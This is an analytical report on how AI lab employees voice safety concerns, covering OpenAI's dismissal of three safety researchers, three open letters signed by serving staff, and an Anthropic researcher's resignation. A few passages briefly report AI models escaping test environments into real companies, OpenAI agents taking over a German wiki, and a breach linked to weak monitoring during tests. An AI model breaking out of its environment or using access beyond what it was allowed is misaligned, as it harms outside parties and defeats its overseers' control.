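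### The phones and the congressional letter

Later in October, reports made the accusation more specific. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspicion that the researchers had leaked model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026).

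A disappearing-messages setting deletes each message after a chosen time. It would help someone hide a leak, but many people use it for ordinary privacy, and people discussing a security breach have good reason not to leave a permanent record on a phone. Finding the setting switched on is therefore much weaker evidence of a leak than finding a secret document in the chat. The setting may also have erased messages that would have cleared the researchers.

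Free Press Journal also notes that the dismissals came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. OpenAI could easily have become stricter about secrets after discovering a suspected spy. That would support both its claim that it was worried about information and the researchers' complaint that the norms had changed without anyone telling them.

On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Constantin reports that they requested answers by 13 November and wanted Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. OpenAI does not appear to have published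 a reply.

### Information, permission and opinion

The two sides may disagree less about what happened than about what OpenAI had permitted. Korbak's role in the investigation involved dealing with outsiders whom OpenAI had allowed to see unpublished records, and the letter acknowledges that Balesni shared edited materials. So when the researchers say they never gave confidential information to outsiders, they presumably mean that they shared only what they believed the company allowed. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers say it was still writing some of them. The rules in force during the summer and any permission from managers would largely settle this, but neither seems to be public.

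No one involved has said that OpenAI gave a public post as its reason. The researchers themselves say the reasons it gave them concerned private contacts and an inbox. The claim that OpenAI really objected to their views on safety is an inference. Balesni said he believed they lost their jobs "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". He was in a good position to judge, but he had also just lost his job and had a reputation to defend.

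According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, which counts against the broadest version of this claim. If the company had wanted to dismiss people simply for supporting a slowdown in public, it could have chosen from hundreds. However, a company that wanted to frighten critics would only need to dismiss a few, and these three were unusually visible. Wang had coined the word "pacing" that the petition's organisers used, and two of the three were lead authors of a position paper on monitorability with contributors from across the industry.

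Wang also wrote that they were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances". The record of an earlier dismissal, that of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is similarly one-sided. When the details became public in 2024, the blogger thezvi warned in *OpenAI #8* that they came from Aschenbrenner himself. Former employees can usually describe their own dismissal, but a company may keep quiet to protect its secrets, the privacy of the people involved or its position in a possible lawsuit, so its silence about the details is poor evidence that it can't justify the dismissal.

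### How a dismissal over information can discourage opinions

Employees who don't know why a colleague was dismissed have to guess what is safe to say, and the cautious ones will allow for the worst explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an OpenAI researcher is thinking of posting a criticism of the company's strategy. The researcher believes the post carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of dismissal if the earlier dismissals were purely about leaks, and a 1 in 20 risk if OpenAI was punishing critics. If the researcher sees a 20% chance that OpenAI was punishing critics, the overall estimated risk is about 1.1%. If OpenAI published enough evidence to lower that chance to 1%, the estimate would fall to about 0.15%. In this example, the doubt makes the estimated risk of the same post about seven times as high, though the company hasn't changed any rule about opinions.

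In 2021 Alibaba, whose cloud division also develops AI models, dismissed an employee who had publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault, saying she had spread false information and damaged its reputation. It also dismissed ten others who had publicised the matter internally, according to the Future of Life Institute. The case did not concern AI, but the stated reason, though harsh, showed staff which kind of speech the company had punished. That left less doubt than at OpenAI, where staff have heard that speaking out was not the problem but have no detailed account of what the problem was.

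Outspoken staff may also worry that their employer will look more closely at everything else they do. Most people who regularly handle confidential material will eventually open the wrong message, send a draft to one person too many or leave a permission in place after they stop needing it. A company that overlooks such lapses in most staff but investigates its critics can cite a real breach when it dismisses one of them, even if the breach is only part of the reason. Nothing published shows that OpenAI did this, but a colleague who reads Wang's account of the inbox could reasonably fear it. The reported checks of personal phones could add to that fear, since they suggest that an investigation may extend to private conversations.

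Researchers also need contact with outsiders to form and test their opinions. A researcher who stops discussing monitoring methods with people at METR loses a source of criticism, and may become less sure of a warning or less able to explain it. This matters more when the company controls most of the other information. Nolan notes that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki, and disclosed it only after independent researchers revealed it.

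Google has had disputes similar to OpenAI's. The Future of Life Institute, in its summary of Google's record, describes several prominent dismissals of employees who had raised ethical or scientific objections, and says the company often presented them as disputes about security or academic standards. Google's description may be accurate in each case, but staff who repeatedly see critics leave for other stated reasons may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that criticism is dangerous.

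The evidence that OpenAI's staff became more afraid is thin and comes mainly from the three researchers, who wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang said she was hearing that people inside the company were spreading vague rumours to discredit them, so the three evidently still had contacts there. They also had an interest in showing that their dismissal had done wider harm. A current employee who was afraid would be unlikely to confirm it under their own name.

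Some staff clearly kept talking. Forlini describes OpenAI employees continuing to argue about the dismissals, and unnamed sources spoke to Axios for its November article on safety disputes. This could mean that staff are not afraid, or that they have moved from signed posts to anonymous interviews. A count of named posts by OpenAI staff about risk and strategy in the months before and after 1 October would help to show which, but nobody seems to have published one.

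### Staff who speak and keep their jobs

The press is more likely to report a dismissal than a critical post that had no consequences, so reported cases are weak evidence of how often speaking out leads to punishment. Three dismissals after 30 critical posts would suggest that speaking out is dangerous, while three after 3,000 would suggest a fairly tolerant employer. Nobody outside the AI companies knows which is closer to the truth at any of them. Hubinger and Gao both gave blunt warnings while employed, which people who follow the subject know because the two are prominent. A less well-known engineer who posts the same thing and hears nothing from a manager will probably never appear in an article.

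Warnings inside a company are even harder to count. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. Constantin reports the lawmakers' complaint that OpenAI left these warnings out when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August. The public learned of the warnings only because a serious incident followed and somebody told a newspaper. Otherwise, there would be no public record of two accurate warnings, or of whatever happened to the employees who gave them.

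Some staff speak anonymously, which leaves their employer no identified person to punish. In July 2025 anonymous insiders at xAI gave Business Insider internal documents about a project in which the company asked more than 200 employees to film their faces and conversations to train its AI model, Grok. The concerns were about privacy and consent, not catastrophic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither xAI nor its founder, Elon Musk, had publicly responded by late 2025. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company looked for the source.

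A lack of reported cases is just as hard to interpret. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute knew of no new public reports of retaliation at OpenAI or Anthropic since that summer. It found no public record of retaliation, leaks or disputes over confidentiality agreements at the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. Staff there may have had little to complain about, they may have been too frightened to speak out, or journalists may have had too few contacts to learn of those who did.

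## Open letters signed by serving staff

Many employees respond to the same open letter, and their employers sometimes make clear whether they approve of it. This allows a comparison that single posts and dismissals don't. Staff at OpenAI and Google signed three prominent letters between 2024 and 2026. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked AI companies to give up some of their control over what staff say. *We Will Not Be Divided* asked the signers' employers to refuse certain military uses of AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) made no demands on the employers, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

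This evidence is observational. The letters differ in subject, wording and date as well as in whether employers supported them, so a difference in the number of signatures can have several causes.

### Two letters without the employers' approval

*A Right to Warn* came out on 4 June 2024, a few weeks after the public learned of OpenAI's exit agreements. The signatories mentioned dangers as severe as human extinction and asked AI companies to:

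- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop punishing such criticism by withholding vested pay;
- give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- let staff raise these concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

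Thirteen people signed the letter. Eight had left OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and six of them gave their names. Five still worked at one of the two companies, and of these only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. The four serving OpenAI employees all signed anonymously. Five people are too few for a meaningful rate, but fear of an employer would produce this pattern, and the signatories wrote that some of them feared retaliation.

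OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline and safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. Axios reported no commitment by OpenAI to the four principles. Google DeepMind did not immediately respond.

*We Will Not Be Divided* concerned a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The signatories wrote that the Pentagon was asking Google and OpenAI for the same permission. They urged the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They argued that the Pentagon could play the companies off against each other only while staff did not know where the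 others stood.

The letter had just over 200 signatures on 26 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. Two days later, 573 current Google employees and 93 current OpenAI employees had signed, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The total was nearly 900 by 10 March, Fortune (2026) reported. The organisers checked that each signatory worked at one of the companies, but let signatories keep their names private. When the letter had a little over 450 signatures, the organisers said roughly half the signatories had given their names, according to Diop's *Google and OpenAI Employees Sign Letter Backing Anthropic in Pentagon Standoff*.

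Silberling (2026) reported in *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter* that neither company's leaders had formally responded by 27 February, although some had informally shown sympathy. OpenAI then made its own agreement with the Pentagon. The letter is little evidence of what staff think about catastrophic risk, but it shows that hundreds of them will sign something their employer has not approved.

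| | A Right to Warn | We Will Not Be Divided | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 4 June 2024 | February 2026 | 28 July 2026 |
| Request | AI companies should accept four principles that protect staff who criticise them or warn about risks | Google and OpenAI should "continue to refuse" the Pentagon permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight | The US government should support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" |
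| Signatories | 13 (4 June 2024) | 666 (28 February 2026), nearly 900 (10 March) | 1,134 (28 July 2026), 1,324 (2 August) |
| Serving staff | 5 of 13 (38%) | All | Nearly all |
| Anonymous | 6 of 13 (46%), including 4 of the 5 serving staff | About half, at a little over 450 signatures | 267 of 1,134 (24%) |
| Employers' response | OpenAI welcomed debate and pointed to its hotline; Google DeepMind did not immediately respond | No formal response by 27 February | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it; Meta declined to comment; Google did not immediately respond |

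### What the Pacing the Frontier signatories asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* argued that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist. The letter asked the US government to back an international effort to create these tools, both technical ones and ones for governance, so that people could control how fast automated AI research advances.

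The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories did not specify what the tools should be, who would control them or what should trigger their use, and they did not mention extinction.

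Many senior people signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four other co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer; Meta's chief scientist; Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer; and Google's vice president for AI safety. Ordinary employees who signed were therefore joining their managers rather than making demands of them, as the signatories of *A Right to Warn* had done.

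OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition the same day. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic said that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. Anthropic had already called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause, as Axios noted, so its staff who signed in July were agreeing with a position their employer had published almost eight weeks earlier.

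Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). On the day Meta's chief scientist appeared on the list, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). thezvi noticed that xAI staff were missing from the early signatures. By 30 July the list included some of them, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026).

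### Who organised it, and what the employers knew

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the petition, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* says the nonprofits organised it and the companies backed it after it went live.

The day after the launch, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, Axios reported. Anthropic's leaders must also have known about the petition before the launch, since Amodei and several co-founders were on the launch-day list. Some executives at Google and Meta knew because they had signed, but this does not show that either company had agreed to the text. It is unclear whether the organisers, while collecting names, told employees who else had signed. An employee who could see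 Amodei's name or the OpenAI chief scientist's would have had much less to fear from signing.

Nate Soares, who had argued with Nanda on LessWrong about how frankly staff should speak, was sure every company's communications team had fought over the wording. He was guessing, but Altman's remark supports the guess in OpenAI's case. Soares welcomed the petition but called it "softpedaling". He would have preferred it to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. thezvi liked that version but thought the word "stop" would have put off many people.

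### One text and many opinions

In *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the launch-day list of signatories and the 70 comments they published with it. The commenters wrote in a personal capacity, and they agreed on the request itself but disagreed about almost everything else.

Some signers wanted AI development to slow down soon. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

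Others signed with much milder views. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one made in a panic. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were most likely but catastrophe was likely enough to take seriously. An anonymous Meta employee said that people had exaggerated the security capabilities of the most advanced models.

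They also disagreed about what the government should do. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, while Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that any new powers would not be "expansive or excessive". Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China, which he believed was willing to cooperate. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down meant directing more research and development towards safety, not doing less of it. Lauren Deason of Meta supported international cooperation to define "pacing", because the term was still unclear.

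Broad wording attracts signatures partly because it hides disagreements like these. thezvi called some of the wording "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and approved, because people could support preparations without first agreeing on the danger. That may be a good way to influence Washington, but it makes it hard to infer what signatories believe from how many signed. The more than 1,300 signatories agree that governments should prepare for a possible slowdown, but the total doesn't show how many want one now, or how many want the long moratorium that a few serving staff had said they wanted on LessWrong.

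The comments are more informative than the signatures, but only 6% of the launch-day signatories left a comment, and people with strong views were probably the most likely to do so. Most commenters blamed competition in general rather than their own employer. Swante Scholz of Google was an exception. He wrote under his own name that he worried "my company is contributing" to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely.

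Only five of the comments were anonymous, and they were no more alarming than the named ones. The most revealing came from someone at Anthropic, who wrote that many politicians still suspect AI's abilities are marketing, while people inside the companies were debating whether AI would be advancing itself beyond human control in two years or in four. This is a direct report of private conversations, but it comes from one unidentified person, and colleagues such as Hadfield sounded much less certain.

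### From 13 names to more than 1,300

The number of signatories rose a hundredfold between *A Right to Warn* and *Pacing the Frontier*. Staff may have become more worried, or their leaders' approval may have removed the risk of signing. If worry explains the rise, one would expect signatories to describe a recent change of mind, and support to grow at every company regardless of what its managers think. If approval explains it, one would expect fewer people to sign anonymously, signatures to be concentrated at companies whose leaders had signed, and the wording to be mild enough for managers to accept.

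Many signatories described a change of mind. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years testing AI capabilities at Google, called the recent pace "a shock". Max Kaufmann of Anthropic found progress much faster than he had expected even a year earlier, and was "quite scared". Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, reported that models were taking over more of the work every month. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now half wished it were harder, according to thezvi. These accounts probably reflect real experience, although signatories risk little by publishing them once their employer has endorsed the petition. OpenAI had also disclosed the Hugging Face breach a week earlier, and Nolan reports that it seems to have alarmed many people inside the labs.

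The fall in anonymity fits the approval explanation better. Four of the five serving staff who signed *A Right to Warn* withheld their names, compared with about a quarter of the launch-day signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026, or slightly more counting the few who gave a pseudonym or only a first name. Safety in numbers could have reduced anonymity without any approval, as threshold models predict. But *We Will Not Be Divided* also had hundreds of signatories, and about half of them withheld their names. Some may have feared the government more than their employer, since the letter opposed the Pentagon.

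In a post quoted by thezvi, Andrew Trask used the launch-day list and employee numbers from LinkedIn to estimate what share of each company's workforce had signed by that evening.

| Company | Signatures at launch | Anonymous | Trask's estimate of the share who signed | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 (24%) | 9.8% | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 (18%) | 3.3% | Endorsed |
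| Google | 191 | 67 (35%) | 1.9% | No immediate response |
| Meta | 62 | 11 (18%) | No estimate | Declined to comment |

Google did not endorse the letter and had the highest share of anonymous signatures, which fits the explanation that staff sign openly when their employer approves. But people at Anthropic hid their names more often than people at OpenAI, although Anthropic's chief executive had signed. Meta gave no endorsement either, yet its rate was as low as OpenAI's. Meta's rate may be low because nervous employees did not sign at all. People may also withhold their names for reasons unrelated to their employer, such as online abuse.

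Anthropic's high share of signatories fits both explanations, because the company attracts people who worry about AI and its leaders had made it easy to say so. The Google estimate is rough. Trask divided signatures from across Google by a workforce of about 10,000, but its parent company, Alphabet, employs nearly 200,000 people. Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees had not signed by that evening. Some may have disagreed, and others may have been busy or not known about the petition.

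Staff at OpenAI and Google signed both of the 2026 letters, which came out five months apart. OpenAI signatures rose from 93 on *We Will Not Be Divided* to 330 on *Pacing the Frontier*, which OpenAI endorsed, while Google signatures fell from 573 to 191. OpenAI signatures therefore rose roughly tenfold relative to Google's. Attributing that whole increase to OpenAI's endorsement assumes that the change of subject affected both workforces equally. It almost certainly did not, because most Google employees do not build advanced AI models and may care much more about military contracts than about automated AI research.

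Google staff do not seem to need approval to sign open letters in large numbers. In April 2026 more than 560 of them, including over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, asked their chief executive to reject classified military work, which the company was reportedly close to accepting, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. So Google's smaller number of signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* probably reflects less interest in the subject, or less recruiting there, as well as any fear of managers.

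The companies' public endorsements can explain only a small part of the total, because most people signed before the endorsements appeared. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) records that the count grew from 1,134 on launch day to 1,324 by 2 August, so about 86% of those signatures were there at the start. The count at OpenAI grew from 330 to 394, the figure Korbak and colleagues reported in October. If the companies' approval influenced staff, it must mostly have done so earlier, through executives who had signed, managers who raised no objection, or positions the companies had already published.

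Outsiders cannot tell whether the four OpenAI employees who signed anonymously in 2024 signed by name in 2026. Three of the people who gave their names in 2024 can be traced to the 2026 letter. Nanda signed both letters as a Google DeepMind employee. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI when they signed *A Right to Warn*, and signed *Pacing the Frontier* as Anthropic employees. None of the three moved from anonymous to named signing, since all were already willing to give their names in 2024 without the employers' approval.

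The wording explains some of the increase, even if neither worry nor approval changed. *A Right to Warn* called on signatories' own employers to stop silencing critics and to tolerate the release of confidential information in some circumstances. Most employees who were worried about AI could have rejected the second demand. *Pacing the Frontier* asked only that the government make preparations. The companies had also hired many more people by then, and the organisers recruited signatories across the industry.

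Some critics thought the mild wording served the companies. According to The Next Web, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that the executives who signed could simply stop. Others repeated the charge that the leading labs want rules that keep out competitors. Signing is weaker evidence of worry if the signatories expected the petition to help their company, though neither criticism shows that they were insincere.

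Worry and approval are also hard to separate because worried executives are more likely to approve of the petition. According to Axios, Altman called the Hugging Face incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had made OpenAI pause its own training. If experiences like this persuaded executives to support the petition, part of the increase in signatures came from a few executives changing their minds, which allowed staff who had been worried for years to sign without going against them.

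## Public statements set against testimony and private records

An open letter shows what employees will put their names to, but not what they say to each other at work. Former employees sometimes describe what colleagues said in private, and lawsuits and leaks sometimes reveal what company leaders wrote without expecting outsiders to read it. Readers can compare these accounts and documents with what the same people or their companies were saying in public.

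### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He worked on pretraining, as he had earlier at OpenAI. Huamani (2026) reports in *'Gambling with our lives'* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). By his account, Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because no rival would act as responsibly.

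He also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but he heard the same people "express fear privately", as Axios quotes him. He named nobody, however, and did not compare what any executive had told a reporter with what that person had said at work.

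He also told The Wall Street Journal that his colleagues had begun to use the words "crunch time" and "endgame" in ordinary conversation, and that he thought AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). "Crunch time" reveals little, since people say it before any product launch, but "endgame" suggests that the speakers think the decisive period has begun.

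Coxon's posts don't support the idea that everyone in the industry is secretly terrified. If OpenAI's staff have not taken in the stakes, "the people building AI" can't all be equally afraid. The staff may accept the danger in principle but seldom think about it. Huamani, reporting for the Associated Press, attributed the belief only to "some" of the people who work on AI.

### What Coxon gave up and what he could have seen

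Coxon left Anthropic after four months, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Employees' shares began vesting only after six months, so he gave up all of his. Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing for a stock market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so the shares were probably worth a lot. Coxon was also leaving the AI industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, so he no longer needed to please an employer in it.

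All this makes it likely that he believed what he wrote. He told Mills that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he had some financial interest in whether people think AI is powerful. But he had called for measures that would hurt OpenAI's business and described it as the less serious of the two companies, so he was probably not trying to promote its shares.

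Critics mostly questioned how much he could know. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised by such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job" (Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), the Daily Caller reported that he started in July, which would make it about two months. Even four months is a short time to learn how a company's executives talk in private. The objection is weaker for OpenAI, where he spent most of his three years in the industry.

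He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he expected the pressure to race to make it cut corners. The Next Web notes that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake. His charge that the companies are irresponsible is therefore a judgement of their strategy. An outsider could reach the same judgement from public facts, but only an insider could have reported, as he did, what colleagues say in private.

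Coxon had planned the announcement. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive article quoting him 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. The planning means that Coxon was choosing his words for an audience, as he said the executives did. People who want attention for a warning often plan its release, and doing so doesn't make the warning insincere.

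He was more measured in the interview with Mills, where he called the word "doom" "kind of silly" and said that serious industry leaders were already on record as thinking human extinction was possible. This narrows his claim about executives. If they have already acknowledged the danger publicly, the main things they leave out of interviews are how frightened they are and perhaps how soon they expect the danger to come.

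### The replies from serving staff

Within hours, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both still worked at Anthropic, replied publicly in support of Coxon. They confirmed some of his claims more clearly than others.

| Coxon's claim | Hubinger | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Agreed that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans, and put the chance above 10% "within the next decade" | Agreed that AI developers believe it could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years |
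| Executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press | Not in the words the press quoted | Wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, but not, in the words the press quoted, that they hide it |
| Anthropic and OpenAI are not acting responsibly | Wrote that Anthropic is trying its best, but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one | Wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors |

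paddo argues that the replies turned one person's claim into a disclosure. This is fair for the belief that AI could kill everyone. Hubinger and Marks lead research teams, had been at Anthropic longer than Coxon, and put their names to it. But they did not clearly confirm that leaders say one thing to reporters and another to colleagues, for which Coxon remains the main named source.

They also gave different time frames. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years. Someone could accept Hubinger's figure and still think nearly all of the risk comes after 2030. People who say AI "could" kill everyone may mean anything from a 1% chance to a likely outcome. Only Hubinger gave a number, which was his personal estimate.

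Marks's remark about seniority matters because senior people give most of the interviews. If they are the most worried, a calm interview with one of them is especially misleading. Senior employees may be more worried because they know more about unreleased models and the company's plans, or because many of Anthropic's first employees joined out of fear of AI. But Marks was giving an impression, and because he leads safety research, he probably talks most to senior people who care about safety. Carlsmith also believed he was more worried than Anthropic's typical leader, which suggests that not all of its leaders are among the most worried.

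Marks also wrote that nobody has a reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour. He pointed out that models from more than one developer had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies, as Nolan reports. These two statements are more useful to a policymaker than his report of what developers believe, because outsiders can check them against published research and the companies' incident reports.

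Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", as did Marks, according to paddo. Two members of OpenAI's safety staff wrote in a personal capacity that they also thought the labs should slow down.

These replies are strong evidence that Anthropic had no general ban on talking about extinction, or did not enforce one against well-known safety researchers. In October, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) described Hubinger as having stayed at Anthropic. The replies are much weaker evidence of what an unknown engineer could write, or what anyone could write about the company's business.

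Hubinger and Marks wrote these posts only after Coxon had taken the larger risk. According to paddo, thezvi called the episode a "preference cascade", the process that threshold models describe. But Hubinger already had a reputation for frankness, and Carlsmith had published a similar warning in 2025. At least in Hubinger's case, Coxon's resignation probably did more to draw an audience than to make it easier for him to speak.

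Neither Hubinger nor Marks repeated Coxon's most damaging accusation, that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. Hubinger defended the company's efforts, and Marks attributed the race to pressure on every company. They may have disagreed with Coxon, which would explain why they still worked at Anthropic. But an employee who agreed with Coxon would have had to contradict the company to say so, and neither Hubinger nor Marks contradicted it.

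### Anthropic's response

Anthropic did not immediately reply to the Associated Press and initially told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to paddo. OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets.

A few days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to work on alignment, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He also promised to give outside evaluators the same permanent access to the company as an employee. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind,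 said the direction was right, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

Amodei disagreed with Coxon about what to do. Coxon had suggested that costly measures might be needed, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo concludes that agreeing with Coxon had no downside for Amodei. This is a little unfair, since outside evaluators with an employee's access could embarrass the company. But paddo is right that Amodei accepted the warning and kept the strategy that Coxon had resigned over.

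Amodei also appeared to support part of Coxon's claim about dishonesty. In an interview on 13 September, he said "for too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Such an admission from a chief executive is significant, but he was talking about the industry, and the statement makes Anthropic look good because the company presents itself as the honest one.

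Amodei is a poor example of an executive who hides his fears, since he has publicly put the risk in double digits. But Coxon's complaint was about phrasing, and Amodei's phrasing varies. In January, according to The Next Web, he warned of a serious civilisational challenge. That phrase covers many problems short of extinction, and a listener who didn't know his estimate could easily take it as milder than what Hubinger wrote.

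Other executives had begun to speak more bluntly before Coxon resigned. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had voiced concern two days earlier. Axios reported that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had also just warned that AI was entering a frightening phase. By September 2026, the gap Coxon described was already closing at the top of both companies. He may have been describing habits he had seen over three years more than the situation that week.

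According to Deutscher, the investor Azeem Azhar wrote that if Anthropic really believed in the danger, the danger should appear in its share prospectus. It did appear there in October, but companies include such passages as a precaution, so this is weaker evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than Azhar hoped.

Anthropic does not appear to have disciplined anyone for the replies or published new guidance on what staff may post. No current colleague seems to have publicly called Coxon's account false, but this does not show that they all agree with it. Once the chief executive had sided with Coxon, an employee who thought both were exaggerating had little to gain by contradicting them. Such employees probably exist, and Hadfield's comment on the July petition was much calmer than Coxon's posts.

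Axios reporters had been talking to dozens of people inside the two companies for months, and found that they sounded "increasingly spooked and concerned". Their reporting fits Coxon's account without depending on him, and it covers more people than the replies on X do. But the reporters chose whom to call, and employees who talk to journalists about safety are probably more worried than those who don't.

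### Testimony to legislators

Coxon was due to appear before the New York City Council on 5 October, alongside representatives of some of the largest AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Council Speaker Julie Menin had urged AI whistleblowers to testify while the council considered a package of bills on AI safeguards.

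Statements of fact are more reliable in testimony to a legislature than in a post, because the speaker faces questions and because knowingly lying to the US Congress is a crime. The gain is smaller for forecasts, since it is almost impossible to prove that someone lied about a probability.

Two former OpenAI insiders testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. William Saunders said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to steal its most advanced models. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said the biggest disconnect between insiders and the public concerned artificial general intelligence. She said many outsiders took it for science fiction or a marketing term, while many people inside the leading companies thought they might build it within 10 or 20 years, and some thought it could be one to three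 years away. She did not accuse the insiders of hiding their forecasts.

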